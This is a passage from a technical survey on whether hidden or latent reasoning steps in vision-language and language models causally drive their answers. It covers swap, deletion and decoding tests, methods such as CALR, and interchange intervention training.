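Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the latent steps at three strengths. No edit changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, and the largest change was an improvement. Replacing the steps with steps from another question slightly raised accuracy in four of the five models. If the steps held useful information about the flag, this swap should have turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The small net changes could still hide many individual answers that changed in both directions.

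### Reading the answer at two positions

To find out where the answer forms, Zhang and colleagues trained two linear probes to predict the correct option (A, B, C or D). One used the last latent vector that the model feeds back into itself, and the other used the hidden state from which the model generates the first token of its answer.

At the answer position, the probes were right for 49% to 69% of questions, depending on the variant, and beat a control with random letters by more than 25 points. At the latent position, they were right for only 33% to 42%. Always guessing A would be right for 37%, since A is the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions, and four of the five probes at the latent position did worse than that. All five were still above the chance rate for equally common options.

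Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model forms its answer after the latent steps. That is probably right, but the probe result alone is weak evidence for it. The model's output layer is itself a linear readout of the state at the answer position, so a probe there should find the answer in any model that often answers correctly. One should also not expect to find the letter in the latent vector, because its target contains the features of a red flag, and nothing in those features indicates that "red" is option B. A model that took the colour from its latent steps and then compared it with the options would give the same pattern of probe results. The edits do count against this explanation, because such a model should do worse when given another question's latent steps.

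Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two probes' accuracies the decodability gap. It ranged from 14 to 37 points, and models with a larger gap tended to lose more accuracy when the latent steps were set to zero or made slightly noisy. They present the gap as a way to predict how much a model relies on its latent steps, but the largest of these losses was 2.6 points, or five questions.

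### An information-bottleneck reading

Zhang and colleagues explain the mismatch through the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good intermediate representation should hold. Such a representation Z keeps little information about the input X beyond what helps to predict the answer Y. Formally, it minimises

β × I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

where I is the mutual information between two quantities and β sets how strongly to compress.

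On this reading, the distance term causes the compression. The target describes only one region of the image, so a latent step that matches it exactly can't also describe the rest. The answer loss is supposed to make the latent step relevant to the answer, but any computation that gets the answer right lowers this loss, even one that doesn't use the latent steps. Cosine similarity measures only the match with the target, so it can rise while the answer depends on other parts of the model.

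This is a version of the general argument for bypass, and Zhang and colleagues offer it as an interpretation, not a proof. They also say that the answer loss flows back through the latent states during training. This seems wrong for the predicted vectors, since training feeds in the true targets instead. The answer can still depend on lower-layer states at the same positions, but the predicted vector is even less directly connected to the answer than the theory suggests.

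### What the comparison supports

The five models differ by up to 14.6 points, even though the latent steps appear to matter little. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the loss's effect on the weights that the latent steps share with the rest of the model.

Their edits support part of this. With the latent steps set to zero, the baseline still beat the two-stage model by about 12 points and the three-stage model by 9.5, compared with gaps of 14 to 15 without the edit. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than what the steps contain, probably the weights.

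But the big difference in this study is that the staged models lost accuracy. Showing that the distance term *improves* a model through shared weights would require a model trained without it, and the comparison doesn't include one. The closest is the variant that dropped the term for the last 1,000 training steps, which scored one question below the baseline.

The correlation of −0.94 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from only five models, and the two staged ones have nearly the same similarity and accuracy. Among the other three, the correlation is about +0.73. Three points are far too few to establish a trend, but they show that the negative sign comes from the difference between staged and unstaged training. Besides the match, the staged models also had wider boxes and used 16 latent steps per stage at test time, compared with 8 in total for the others.

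V* has only 191 questions, so each is worth about half a point. The staged models scored 13 points below the baseline, a difference of 25 questions that is hard to dismiss, whereas the noisy variant beat the baseline by only three questions. Zhang and colleagues resampled accuracy to account for the small number of questions and got an interval of −0.99 to −0.61 for the correlation. However, they trained each variant with one random seed, so the interval doesn't account for variation between training runs. The study shows convincingly that a closer match can come with worse answers, but not that a closer match generally causes them.

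### The same pattern in published systems

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, using other groups' models. One of these, Monet, learns its latent steps from a teacher model that is given the cropped region. When they replaced every latent step in Monet with a single vector, the same for all questions, accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V*, from 71.1% to 70.1% on a set of high-resolution images, and from 46.9% to 46.2% on a set of real-world scenes.

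They also tested Mirage, a model for planning routes around obstacles, after each of its two training stages. Without any edits, its accuracy was 64.2% after the first stage and 77.0% after the second. Replacing its hidden steps with a fixed vector or pure noise, or adding noise to them, changed these figures by less than one point. Replacing them with values close to zero cut the second-stage model's accuracy to 35.5%. The model also began to repeat itself, so this edit probably disrupted it without revealing anything about the content of its steps.

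To examine that content more directly, Li and colleagues wrote 30 new questions about the image regions that Monet's latent steps should describe. Given only the latent steps, the model did worse than guessing from the text of the question. With the image, it got 76.7% right. This is a better test than a probe for the option letter because the questions are about what the region looks like. But the test is small, and Monet had never learned to answer without an image.

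Viveiros and colleagues tested four systems, including Monet and LVR, the design Zhang and colleagues used as their baseline. The table gives accuracy on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, which supplied much of the training data for every system except ILVR. "True features" means the targets computed from the correct region, and "RL" marks models given additional reinforcement learning.

| System | Own steps | True features | Unrelated region | Zeros | Steps skipped |
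|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62% | 63% | 64% | 59% | 60% |
| LVR | 73% | 77% | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| LanteRn | 78% | 79% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| LanteRn, RL | 83% | 83% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Monet | 76% | 77% | 75% | 41% | 78% |
| Monet, RL | 83% | 86% | 81% | 85% | 83% |

With 3,000 questions, a difference of a few points represents dozens of answers. Across three benchmarks, every model had at least one replacement for its latent steps that didn't significantly lower its score. Substituting the true image features helped little, so poor latent steps can't be the whole explanation. LVR gained four points with the true features and five when it skipped the latent steps altogether.

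Monet without reinforcement learning relied on its hidden steps but hardly on the image information in them. Replacing the steps with zeros almost halved its accuracy, but replacing them with features from an unrelated image lowered it by only one point. On GQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, zeros also cut its accuracy from 70.2% to 33.8%, while features from an unrelated image left it at 69.8%.

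### Targets that add nothing

Viveiros and colleagues attribute the bypass to the training data. The target usually comes from a crop of an image that is already in the model's input, and compressing the crop into a few vectors loses detail. The model therefore gains little from learning to use these vectors when it can use the original image.

They tested this by retraining LanteRn with meaningless placeholders instead of latent features. It scored 79%, the same as a version that received the true features even at test time. When they masked the relevant region in the input image, so that only the latent features showed it, the model scored 75% with the true features and 59% to 61% with uninformative replacements.

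A more realistic test used shapes like Tetris pieces. The model saw one shape before and after a rotation and had to choose the picture of another shape rotated the same way. Here the target came from a picture of the second shape after its rotation, which the input doesn't display as such. Accuracy was 86% with the true features and about 25%, which is chance, with noise or zeros.

A model can learn to use latent features when they make its task easier. *Oddin* (2026) provides some evidence for this, using a model that reasons about changing scenes and then generates an image. On a task with falling dominoes, the model's latent steps attend to the dominoes about to fall next, and blocking access to latent steps affects the final image.

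The Tetris model did much worse when it had to produce the steps itself. Its accuracy was 33%, about the same as the 34% for a version trained with placeholders. Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to a second problem, which they call collapse. The model's latent steps were almost identical across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

Collapse also affects the published systems. In a test on 300 VisCoT questions, the target closest to the model's latent steps was the correct one 3.3% of the time for LVR and at most 2% for the other systems, compared with 0.3% by chance. Using these steps to infer which part of the image the model relied on would therefore nearly always give the wrong answer.

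This also shows that an average cosine similarity can mean little. If many targets have an average similarity of s with one another, a model that always outputs their average direction scores about √s. For LVR's targets, s was 0.22, so such a model would score roughly 0.47. LVR's own steps scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

LVR's later steps came closer to their targets when its earlier inputs were the true features, so errors seem to build up as the model feeds its own steps back in. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) therefore supervises the steps the model generates itself, and reports that the answer then depends more on the latent steps it attends to most.

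### Blocking the direct view of the image

If the answer bypasses the latent steps because it can attend to the image directly, the obvious remedy is to block that access. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, did this for the first part of training. They added 16 latent positions after the question and let only those positions attend to the image, so visual information had to pass through them to reach the answer. They then lifted the restriction and continued training. They used no target features in either stage.

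On a task about locating objects, deleting the latent positions at test time reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 76.2%. In a version trained without the restriction, accuracy was 79.5% with or without those positions. These percentages are consistent with a test of 122 questions, so the drop would be nine questions. Restoring the restriction at test time gave more convincing evidence. The model trained under it still scored 70.5%, but the version trained without it scored 43.4%, no better than guessing.

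The restriction has to keep both the question and the answer from attending directly to the image. When Li, Shang and colleagues restricted only the answer, accuracy with the latent positions was 77.9%, lower even than with no restriction. The words of the question could still take in information from the image and pass it to the answer.

The design by Park and colleagues puts a repeatedly updated state on the only path from image to answer, and it keeps this restriction at test time. Replacing the state with one from an example with a different answer cut accuracy on V* from 81.2% to 14.0%, and replacing it with random noise cut accuracy to 35.6%. Restoring the answer's direct access to the image raised these figures only to 17.4% and 44.5%, so the model still mostly answered from the state, as it had learned to do.

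Park and colleagues also swapped states between pairs of images that share a question but have different answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%, which is exactly 100% minus the original accuracy. One would expect this if the model always gave the answer it would have given for the other image, and the model's architecture guarantees that it does.

*Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines such a restriction with supervision of the latent steps. One small decoder must recover the coordinates of a relevant box from each supervised latent step, and another must match a description of the box's contents. In the last phase of training, the model increasingly often has to answer without direct access to the image or the question. At test time it can attend to everything again.

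Removing the restriction from training lowered accuracy more than removing any other component, including either kind of supervision. It also made the latent steps much more alike, within a question and between questions. This suggests that the restriction prevents collapse as well as bypass, and that supervision alone was not enough to prevent either. But Cui, Long and colleagues report no test that swaps the steps while the image is visible, so it is unknown whether the answer follows the decoded boxes at test time.

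## Hidden reasoning steps trained on pictures of worked solutions

A developer can also turn a written solution into a picture and train a model's hidden steps to match features of that picture. These features encode the written reasoning, so a network that reads text from images can turn the hidden steps back into text. Wei and colleagues tested two systems of this kind. In one, the answers depended on having the hidden steps but not on what the steps contained. The other system's hidden steps contained real reasoning, but its answers barely depended on them. Their own method, CALR, does much better on both problems, though part of the evidence comes from a decoder that was also used to train it.

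### From a written solution to a few vectors

Suppose the worked solution to the pencil problem is "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31". During training, software draws this text as an image, and a vision encoder turns it into a series of vectors, each covering several words or symbols. The model learns to produce similar vectors after it reads the question and before it answers. At test time the model gets no picture, so it has to work out the solution itself.

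Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present the continuous system in *Render-of-Thought*. They draw each solution on a single line and use the model's own vision encoder to convert the picture into target vectors. In the first training stage, they freeze the language model and train a small added network to convert its hidden states into these targets. In the second, they drop the matching loss and train the language model on the answer alone, so nothing directly penalises hidden steps that drift from the targets. The model produces 32 vectors for each grade-school problem.

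*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the discrete system, DLR. DLR replaces each vector from the picture with the nearest entry in a codebook of 10,000 vectors. Each entry, or code, becomes an extra word in the model's vocabulary, so the model can learn to predict a solution's codes the way it predicts text. The model uses about six codes per problem. A decoder that writes out the solution helps shape the codebook, but its gradients don't reach the language model while the model learns to produce the codes.

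### Two opposite failures

Wei and colleagues ran both systems on the same 300 randomly chosen GSM8K problems. They used the released Render-of-Thought model and their own reproduction of DLR, without its final stage of reinforcement learning. After each model produced its hidden steps, they changed what the answer stage received.

| What the answer stage received | Render-of-Thought | DLR |
|---|---|---|
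| Question and the model's own steps | 43% | 53% |
| Question and another problem's steps | 42% | 53% |
| Question and the same fixed steps every time | 43% | 53% |
| Question and random vectors of matching size | 1% | 52% |
| Question only | 1% | 51% |
| The model's own steps only | 2% | 1% |

Render-of-Thought needed suitable vectors in its hidden reasoning positions, but those vectors did not need to contain information about the current problem. When its hidden steps were swapped for those from another problem, it performed almost as well, and 98% of its answers stayed the same. The deletion test alone would make the model seem to depend completely on its hidden reasoning.

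Wei and colleagues describe these vectors as interchangeable control signals. Alternatively, the positions may let the model do more computation. Even when every problem gets the same vectors, the layers above them can still use the question, and deleting the positions prevents that computation. Under either explanation, decoding the vectors would not show how the model reached its answer.

Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the vectors became nearly identical after a certain point in the sequence. They suggested that the early vectors hold the core reasoning and the later ones only maintain context. The swap is evidence against this, because it replaced the early vectors too.

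A decoding test alone would be misleading for DLR. Wei and colleagues passed its codes to DeepSeek-OCR2, a network that reads text from image features, and compared the decoded text with written solutions. The text contained 53% of the arithmetic steps in the current problem's solution, but only 13% of the steps in another problem's solution. A step counted only if its numbers, operation and result were all correct. The codes therefore contained reasoning about the current problem, but deleting all of them lowered accuracy by only two points.

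Chang and colleagues relied on decoding when they called the codes a "reliable causal carrier" of the computation. One of their own examples, in which a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each, should have raised doubts. The decoded text multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, yet the model correctly answers that the tree starts to earn money after one year. Chang and colleagues attribute the wrong numbers to noise in the decoding. Another possibility is that the model worked out the answer from the question.

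DLR's 51% without its codes is also much higher than the 26.2% that Wang and colleagues measured for the same base model trained to answer directly. Training on the codes may therefore have improved the weights, as seems to happen in some models trained on written steps. But the comparison is rough, because DLR's training updated the whole language model, while the direct-answer model's training updated only small adapters.

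The swap is better evidence than the decoding result because it doesn't depend on a decoder. DeepSeek-OCR2 recovered only 1% of the steps from Render-of-Thought, but Render-of-Thought had learned to match a different vision encoder, so DeepSeek-OCR2 might have missed information that was there.

For DLR, the decoding and deletion results may describe slightly different set-ups. The reproduction scored 44.0% on the full test set in the decoding comparison, nine points lower than in the interventions. That gap is larger than a random choice of 300 problems would normally explain. The interventions also used six pooled codes per problem.

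The version of DLR trained with reinforcement learning might rely on its codes more. When Chang and colleagues cut off its codes after the fourth, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 12.4 points. But the sudden cut-off itself could have disrupted the model, and Wei and colleagues did not run their swaps on this version.

### A reader that cannot see the question

In both systems, the answer stage receives the question, so training can reach a low answer loss even if that stage doesn't use the content of the hidden steps. CALR adds a reader that receives only those steps.

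First, Wei and colleagues compress the picture of each solution. DeepSeek-OCR2's encoder turns it into 256 vectors, and a small network called a resampler reduces these to 32. Dense parts of the page get more of the 32 vectors than sparse parts. They train the resampler by having DeepSeek-OCR2's decoder transcribe the solution from the 32 vectors. On GSM8K, the transcriptions had a character similarity of 99.1% to the original text.

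Next, they train the reader, an adapted copy of the base model that receives the 32 vectors without the question. One special token prompts it to give the answer, and another prompts it to give the full derivation. The reader answers 96.7% of problems correctly from these reference vectors, and 0.5% from a blank page. They then freeze the reader.

The main model can now learn to produce 32 vectors from the question. Its vectors go to both the frozen reader and the frozen decoder, and training minimises

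answer loss (reader) + η × derivation loss (reader) + λ × derivation loss (decoder)

where η and λ are weights. The gradients pass through the frozen networks to the vectors and the model that produced them. Because the reader is frozen, the vectors have to work in a reader that learned from pictures of real solutions, so the two can't develop a private code together.

At first the model produces all 32 vectors at once. In a second phase, it produces them in four blocks of eight, using the earlier blocks as input for each new one. After the first block, training hides the question half the time, so the model must then rely on the earlier blocks.

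In one version, the frozen reader generates the final answer without access to the question. In the main version, a second reader inside the model generates the answer with access to the question, although training sometimes removes that access.

### Accuracy and reliance

The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with much larger numbers.

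| Training | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 26.2% | 9.5% |
| Render-of-Thought | 37.8% | 14.1% |
| DLR without reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 14.7% |
| DLR with reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 18.3% |
| CALR, answer without the question | 62.1% | 16.1% |
| CALR, main version | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Written reasoning | 81.2% | 53.4% |

CALR scored 26 points higher on GSM8K than Render-of-Thought, which also uses 32 continuous vectors. On GSM-Hard the gain was only 2.7 points, and written reasoning scored much higher. The weakness seems to be in producing the vectors rather than reading them, since the frozen reader's accuracy falls from 96.7% with the reference vectors to 62.5% with vectors the model generates.

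We can't attribute all 26 points to the question-blind reader, because CALR also uses a different image encoder and trains for longer. A model that produced all its vectors at once scored 39.7% when it was trained without the frozen reader's losses and the internal reader always received the question. Adding the frozen reader raised this to 46.8%, and sometimes hiding the question from the internal reader raised it to 52.2%. Producing the vectors in blocks raised it to 63.8%, but only to 56.3% when Wei and colleagues left out the frozen reader during that phase.

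CALR responded very differently to the interventions. On the same 300 problems, swapping in another problem's steps cut its accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the question was still visible. Deleting the steps cut it to 0.8%. Hiding the question but keeping the steps lowered accuracy only to 61.9%.

Judging by gradients, Render-of-Thought would misleadingly seem to rely more on its hidden steps than CALR does, even though Render-of-Thought's steps were interchangeable. In Render-of-Thought, a small change to the hidden steps affected the answer loss about as much as a change to the question (a ratio of 1.12), while in CALR it had much less effect (0.26).

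### Does the derivation do any work?

A model can pass the deletion, swap and decoding tests even if its readable derivation plays no part in producing the answer. Its hidden steps could store the answer for the reader to copy, alongside the derivation. CALR's training encourages the model to store the answer, because the reader isn't given the question and has to get the answer from the steps. The ablations don't rule out an unused derivation, because they switch the reader's answer and derivation losses on and off together.

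Wei and colleagues tested whether later blocks depend on earlier ones. They changed the earlier blocks, had the model regenerate the later ones from them, and gave the answer stage the original earlier blocks with the new later ones. Replacing the earlier blocks with zeros cut accuracy from 63.8% to 38.7%, and replacing them with another problem's blocks cut it to 45.4%. A model trained to produce all its vectors at once stayed at about 51% in the same test. The later blocks in CALR use something from the earlier ones, but it could be an early guess at the answer.

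Their best experiment uses an interchange intervention between two problems with the same final answer but different first intermediate values, and it rules out a copied answer on most of the problems tested. For the pencil problem, 3 × 12 − 5 = 31, a suitable partner would be 4 × 10 − 9 = 31, whose first product is 40. Putting the partner's state into the pencil problem should again give 40 − 5 = 35, whereas a copied answer would still be 31.

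Wei and colleagues replaced the second of the four blocks in this way and had the model regenerate the last two. The frozen reader then received the original first two blocks and the new last two. It gave the predicted answer in 75.0% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80.0% in another.

They also tried partners with the same intermediate value but a different answer, such as 6 × 6 − 9 = 27. If the block had carried the partner's answer forward, the result should have moved away from the original 31. The model still gave the original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, the same rates as when they replaced the block with itself. This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate value to compute later steps, and that little of the answer leaks through that block.

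In a third control, they changed the second block only in the reader's input and did not regenerate the later blocks. The reader gave the predicted answer in 0.8% of cases, so it doesn't redo the calculation from the intermediate value. That value matters while the model is producing its hidden steps, but by the time the reader answers, the result is apparently already in the later blocks. To correct a mistaken step in CALR, one would have to change it before the model generates the rest.

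The experiment covers problems the model mostly gets right. With its own block put back, the model was correct 82.5% to 87.5% of the time, compared with about 64% on the full test set. The answers also came from the frozen reader, not the internal reader that the main version uses. It is unclear whether the decoded steps would reveal the mistake in problems that CALR gets wrong.

### Decoding with a network used in training

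DeepSeek-OCR2 recovered 74% of the arithmetic steps in the current problem's solution from CALR's hidden steps, and 7% of the steps in another problem's solution. This shows that the model can satisfy its readout on new problems and that the decoded text isn't generic. But CALR was trained to produce vectors that this same decoder could turn into the right derivation, so the result isn't an independent check on what the hidden steps contain.

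CALR also has an advantage in the comparison with the other two systems, because only its language model was trained against this decoder. The 74% average does not show how many derivations were complete. The decoded text had a character similarity of only 0.34 to the written solutions, although a correct derivation can be worded differently.

The decoder may also supply text that the vectors don't contain. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version, DeepSeek-OCR, on pages of ordinary text and pages of random letters. In its most compressed mode, precision fell from roughly 90% to 20% when the letters formed no words. DeepSeek-OCR also replaced odd words with more plausible ones, reading "Squeaker" as "Square". DeepSeek-OCR2 might likewise supply the 36 in "3 × 12 = 36" itself, as SIM-CoT's decoder could. Comparing the text with another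 problem's solution wouldn't reveal this, because 3 and 12 come from the current problem.

The substitution experiment avoids these doubts because it doesn't use DeepSeek-OCR2's decoder to judge the result. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the decoded text contains the value the model used. To test this, an experimenter could decode the partner's block first and predict the new answer from the number in the decoded text, including when that number is wrong.

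## Training on interventions instead of readouts

A readout loss doesn't reward a network for using the supervised state to produce its answer. A developer can reward that use directly by including interchange interventions in training. The training code replaces part of a hidden state with its value from another input, then penalises the network if it doesn't give the answer that the new value should produce. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as interchange intervention training (IIT). It has worked well in small networks, but the developer has to know the right intermediate steps in advance, and there are few examples of its use on large language models.

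### The loss

The developer first writes a causal model of the task, which is a small program with named intermediate variables. For the pencil problem, the only intermediate variable is the product. The developer also assigns each variable to a fixed part of the network, such as 50 of the numbers in one hidden state.

At each training step, the network runs on a base input b and a source input s. The training code copies the part assigned to variable V from the source run into the base run, which then continues to an answer. The causal model goes through the same swap, and its output serves as the correct label:

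interchange loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of loss(N(b, V ← s), C(b, V ← s))

Here N(b, V ← s) is the network's output on b when the part assigned to V comes from its run on s, and C(b, V ← s) is the causal model's output after the same swap. For a swap from 4 × 10 − 7 into 3 × 12 − 5, the correct output is again 35, and training penalises the network for any other output. Developers usually also add the ordinary task loss.

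Unlike a readout loss, the interchange loss applies to the final answer, so it also trains the layers after the state. The layers before the state are updated through both runs. However, this loss does not require any particular readout to work. The network can store the product in any form its later layers can use, so a person still needs a decoder to read it.

In the three-bit example, all four networks had a readout loss of zero, but only the intended one passes every swap. The intervention loss would therefore penalise the other three.

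### A swap worked through

The smallest example that Geiger and colleagues give is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs, a and b, are 1. It has two hidden units:

u₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

u₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network answers "true" if u₁ + u₂ is above 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. The causal model assigns a to the first unit and b to the second. A readout with a cut-off at 0.25 would decode both perfectly.

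If the base is a = 0, b = 1 and the source is a = 1, b = 0, swapping the first unit gives the causal model a = 1 and b = 1, so it outputs "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs and both units, the network fails 6 of 32 swaps, for an interchange-intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

A single training update on this swap raised the 0.45 to about 0.50 and the 0.5 to about 0.55, and slightly changed the output weights and the threshold. The network then passed all 32 swaps. The original fault was mild, since the network already used both units, but neither its answers nor a readout would have revealed it.

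### Against a readout loss on the same variables

Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with two other methods. Multi-task training attaches linear readouts to the same parts of the network and trains them to predict the same variables. Data augmentation makes the swaps in the inputs instead of the hidden states and uses the causal model to label the results.

One task shows an image network four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images left out certain digits at certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. The test measured whether the network could handle these missing combinations.

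| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Readout loss | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| IIT, swaps within a position only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| IIT, swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| IIT between positions, plus readout loss | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

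IIT beats the readout loss by 94 points in accuracy, mostly because its full version trains the network on combinations missing from the images. For example, it can move the hidden state for a 2 from the bottom left to the top right. Data augmentation does the same with the images themselves, but the network trained with the readout loss saw no such new combinations. When Geiger and colleagues restricted swaps to the same position, IIT failed the test as badly as the readout loss did.

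On the training images, where the comparison is fairer, the readout loss raised interchange accuracy by only about half a point, while training on swaps within a position raised it by more than ten. Training the digits to be decodable hardly changed how the network used them. The standard network already did well, partly because the four assigned parts make up an entire layer, so the network can't bypass them. Many swaps are also easy to pass because replacing a digit that isn't the answer usually shouldn't change the output.

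On a second task, the readout loss did much better. A network had to turn a command such as "walk to the yellow square" into a series of moves on a grid. In the colour test, the network had seen yellow circles and red squares in training but never a command about a yellow square. In the size test, no training command had mentioned a small cylinder.

| Training | Accuracy, colour test | Interchange accuracy, colour test | Accuracy, size test | Interchange accuracy, size test |
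|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 35.6% |
| Readout loss | 76.9% | 68.4% | 39.5% | 45.8% |
| IIT | 74.1% | 70.6% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 75.3% |

On the colour test, the readout loss raised interchange accuracy by 24 points, almost as much as IIT did. It seems a readout loss can sometimes lead a network to use the supervised state. But part of the rise may come from better performance, because a network that often gets the moves wrong will also fail many swaps. On the size test, only IIT improved accuracy. These results are averages over three training runs, which often differed by several points.

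For the third task, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The causal model had one intermediate variable, the relation between the sentences' verb phrases. When they assigned this variable to the sixth layer or later, IIT brought both accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. Data augmentation also made accuracy nearly perfect, but its interchange accuracy was very low.

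This is the clearest case of two equally accurate networks where only one uses the assigned state. The augmented network might still work out the relation between the verb phrases elsewhere, since nothing in its training favoured the assigned state.

Adding a readout loss to IIT gave the best results on the first two tasks, and on the third task when the variable was in the sixth layer or later. The two losses seem to complement each other, perhaps because the readout loss helps the network form the variable and the interchange loss makes later layers use it.

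### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues' proof uses the fact that no term in the interchange loss can be negative. If the sum is zero, every term is zero, so the network's output matches the causal model's on every swap in the sum. If the sum covers all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network for that variable. In practice, developers train on a sample of pairs, and the loss rarely reaches zero. A network can still pass every swap with some loss remaining, as the two-input network did after its update.

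The guarantee applies only to the causal model the developer chose. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) warns that IIT trains the network to follow the causal model even if that model is wrong.

It also applies only to the chosen location. Fixing the location before training avoids the kind of flexible search that let Sutter and colleagues fit an algorithm even to very small language models that can't do the task. But a poor choice of location can make training fail, as IIT did in the digit task when Geiger and colleagues assigned the variables to layers near the output.

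Swaps are also limited because they can create hidden states that no input produces. In the two-input network, no input gives u₁ = 0.45 and u₂ = 0.5 together. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push hidden states outside their normal range. They also built examples in which such states activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer for the wrong reason.

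A network could therefore reach zero loss by using the assigned state only when that state disagrees with the rest of the network, as it does after a swap, and computing its output another way on ordinary inputs. Training probably won't find this solution often, because the network would need extra machinery to detect the disagreement, but the loss doesn't rule it out. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a search for variables in a 7-billion-parameter language model by adding a penalty that keeps swapped states close to natural ones, and the search worked equally well. A developer could try a similar penalty in IIT.

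### Penalising parts with no assigned role

IIT swaps only the parts of the network that have a variable assigned to them, so the other parts can still affect the answer. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that computes 3x + 2. The assigned unit holds 3x, two other units hold x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three plus 2. The two extra units cancel, so swapping the assigned unit gives the predicted answer. But when x is 1, replacing only the unit that holds x with its value for x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8.

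Their strict version of IIT adds a loss on the unassigned parts:

strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of loss(N(b, U ← s), y_b)

Here U is a part of the network with no assigned variable, and y_b is the correct answer for b. Swapping U should leave the answer unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues needed networks whose workings they knew to check whether interpretability tools find the right parts. They took most of their causal models from Tracr, a tool that converts short programs into transformers, and trained new transformers to match them. On 16 tasks, they compared networks trained with and without the strictness loss. All the networks reached 100% interchange accuracy on validation data. Swapping unassigned parts often changed the answer in networks trained without the strictness loss, but had little effect in those trained with it.

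The result depends on the intervention. Replacing an unassigned part with its average value also had no effect, but replacing it with zeros did. The strictness loss allows unassigned parts to make a constant contribution, and zeroing them removes that contribution. Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks may not entirely follow the intended programs, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The networks are very small, and each performs only one task.

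The strictness loss also requires a more complete causal model. In the pencil problem, the number of pencils given away affects the answer, so it would need an assigned place too. Otherwise, the loss would penalise the network for using it.

### Letters and blood glucose

*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu et al., 2022) used IIT to teach T5-small, a small language model, to spell. Language models read text in chunks, so they often misidentify the letters in a word. Huang and colleagues assigned each letter to 16 numbers in a hidden state and swapped these numbers between words. If the model is reversing "abc" and the numbers for "c" are replaced with those for the "d" in "def", it should write "dba".

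This training made it possible to write letters into the model. When a word contained chunks the model hadn't seen in training, Huang and colleagues inserted the average vector for each letter. In a version that wrote its output letter by letter, accuracy at reversing such words rose from 5.7% to 87.7%, which the model could hardly have achieved without using the inserted letters. A model designed to read individual letters still did better, at 99.1%. Huang and colleagues did not compare IIT with a readout loss on the same letters.

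Esponera and Cinà applied IIT to predicting blood glucose, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes as the causal model. Their network had 13 modules, one for each simulated quantity, such as the amount of glucose in the stomach. They trained it on 160 virtual patients and tested it on 30 others. IIT reduced the typical error by about 16 mg/dL half an hour after breakfast, and by about 23 mg/dL after 45 minutes.

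To make the simulator fit the network, they had compressed its time steps and removed feedback between some of the quantities, so the network learned from a causal model they knew was less realistic. When they restored the feedback, none of the network designs they tried improved on every measure at every time. They also had too few patients to test whether the gains were statistically significant, and the best published models were more accurate.

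Still, a developer can break down the interchange loss by module to find the parts of a causal model that a network follows least well. Here, the loss never reached zero, and it was highest for the modules representing glucose in the blood and tissues.

### Few uses on large language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly used the interchange loss to study language models without changing them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) freezes the language model Llama and trains only a set of directions in its hidden states, so that swapping along those directions produces the answers an algorithm predicts. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar with a more flexible mapping. Both methods look for a variable that the model already uses, rather than training the model to use one.

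*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) is the closest recent example of training a language model this way, though on a small scale. It trained GPT-2 small to explain the decisions of a separate classifier that takes both images and text. The explainer's output goes into a trainable copy of the classifier's last layers, and an interchange loss penalizes differences between the effects of swaps in the copy and swaps in the original.

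Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that this makes the explainer a causal abstraction of the classifier, but that doesn't show that the written explanation is faithful. The copy receives the explainer's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the whole explanation, while a person sees only the chosen words. The scores can carry information that the words don't, much as soft concept values do. The swaps also take place in the copy, which isn't used after training, rather than in GPT-2's hidden states.

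### Knowing the steps in advance

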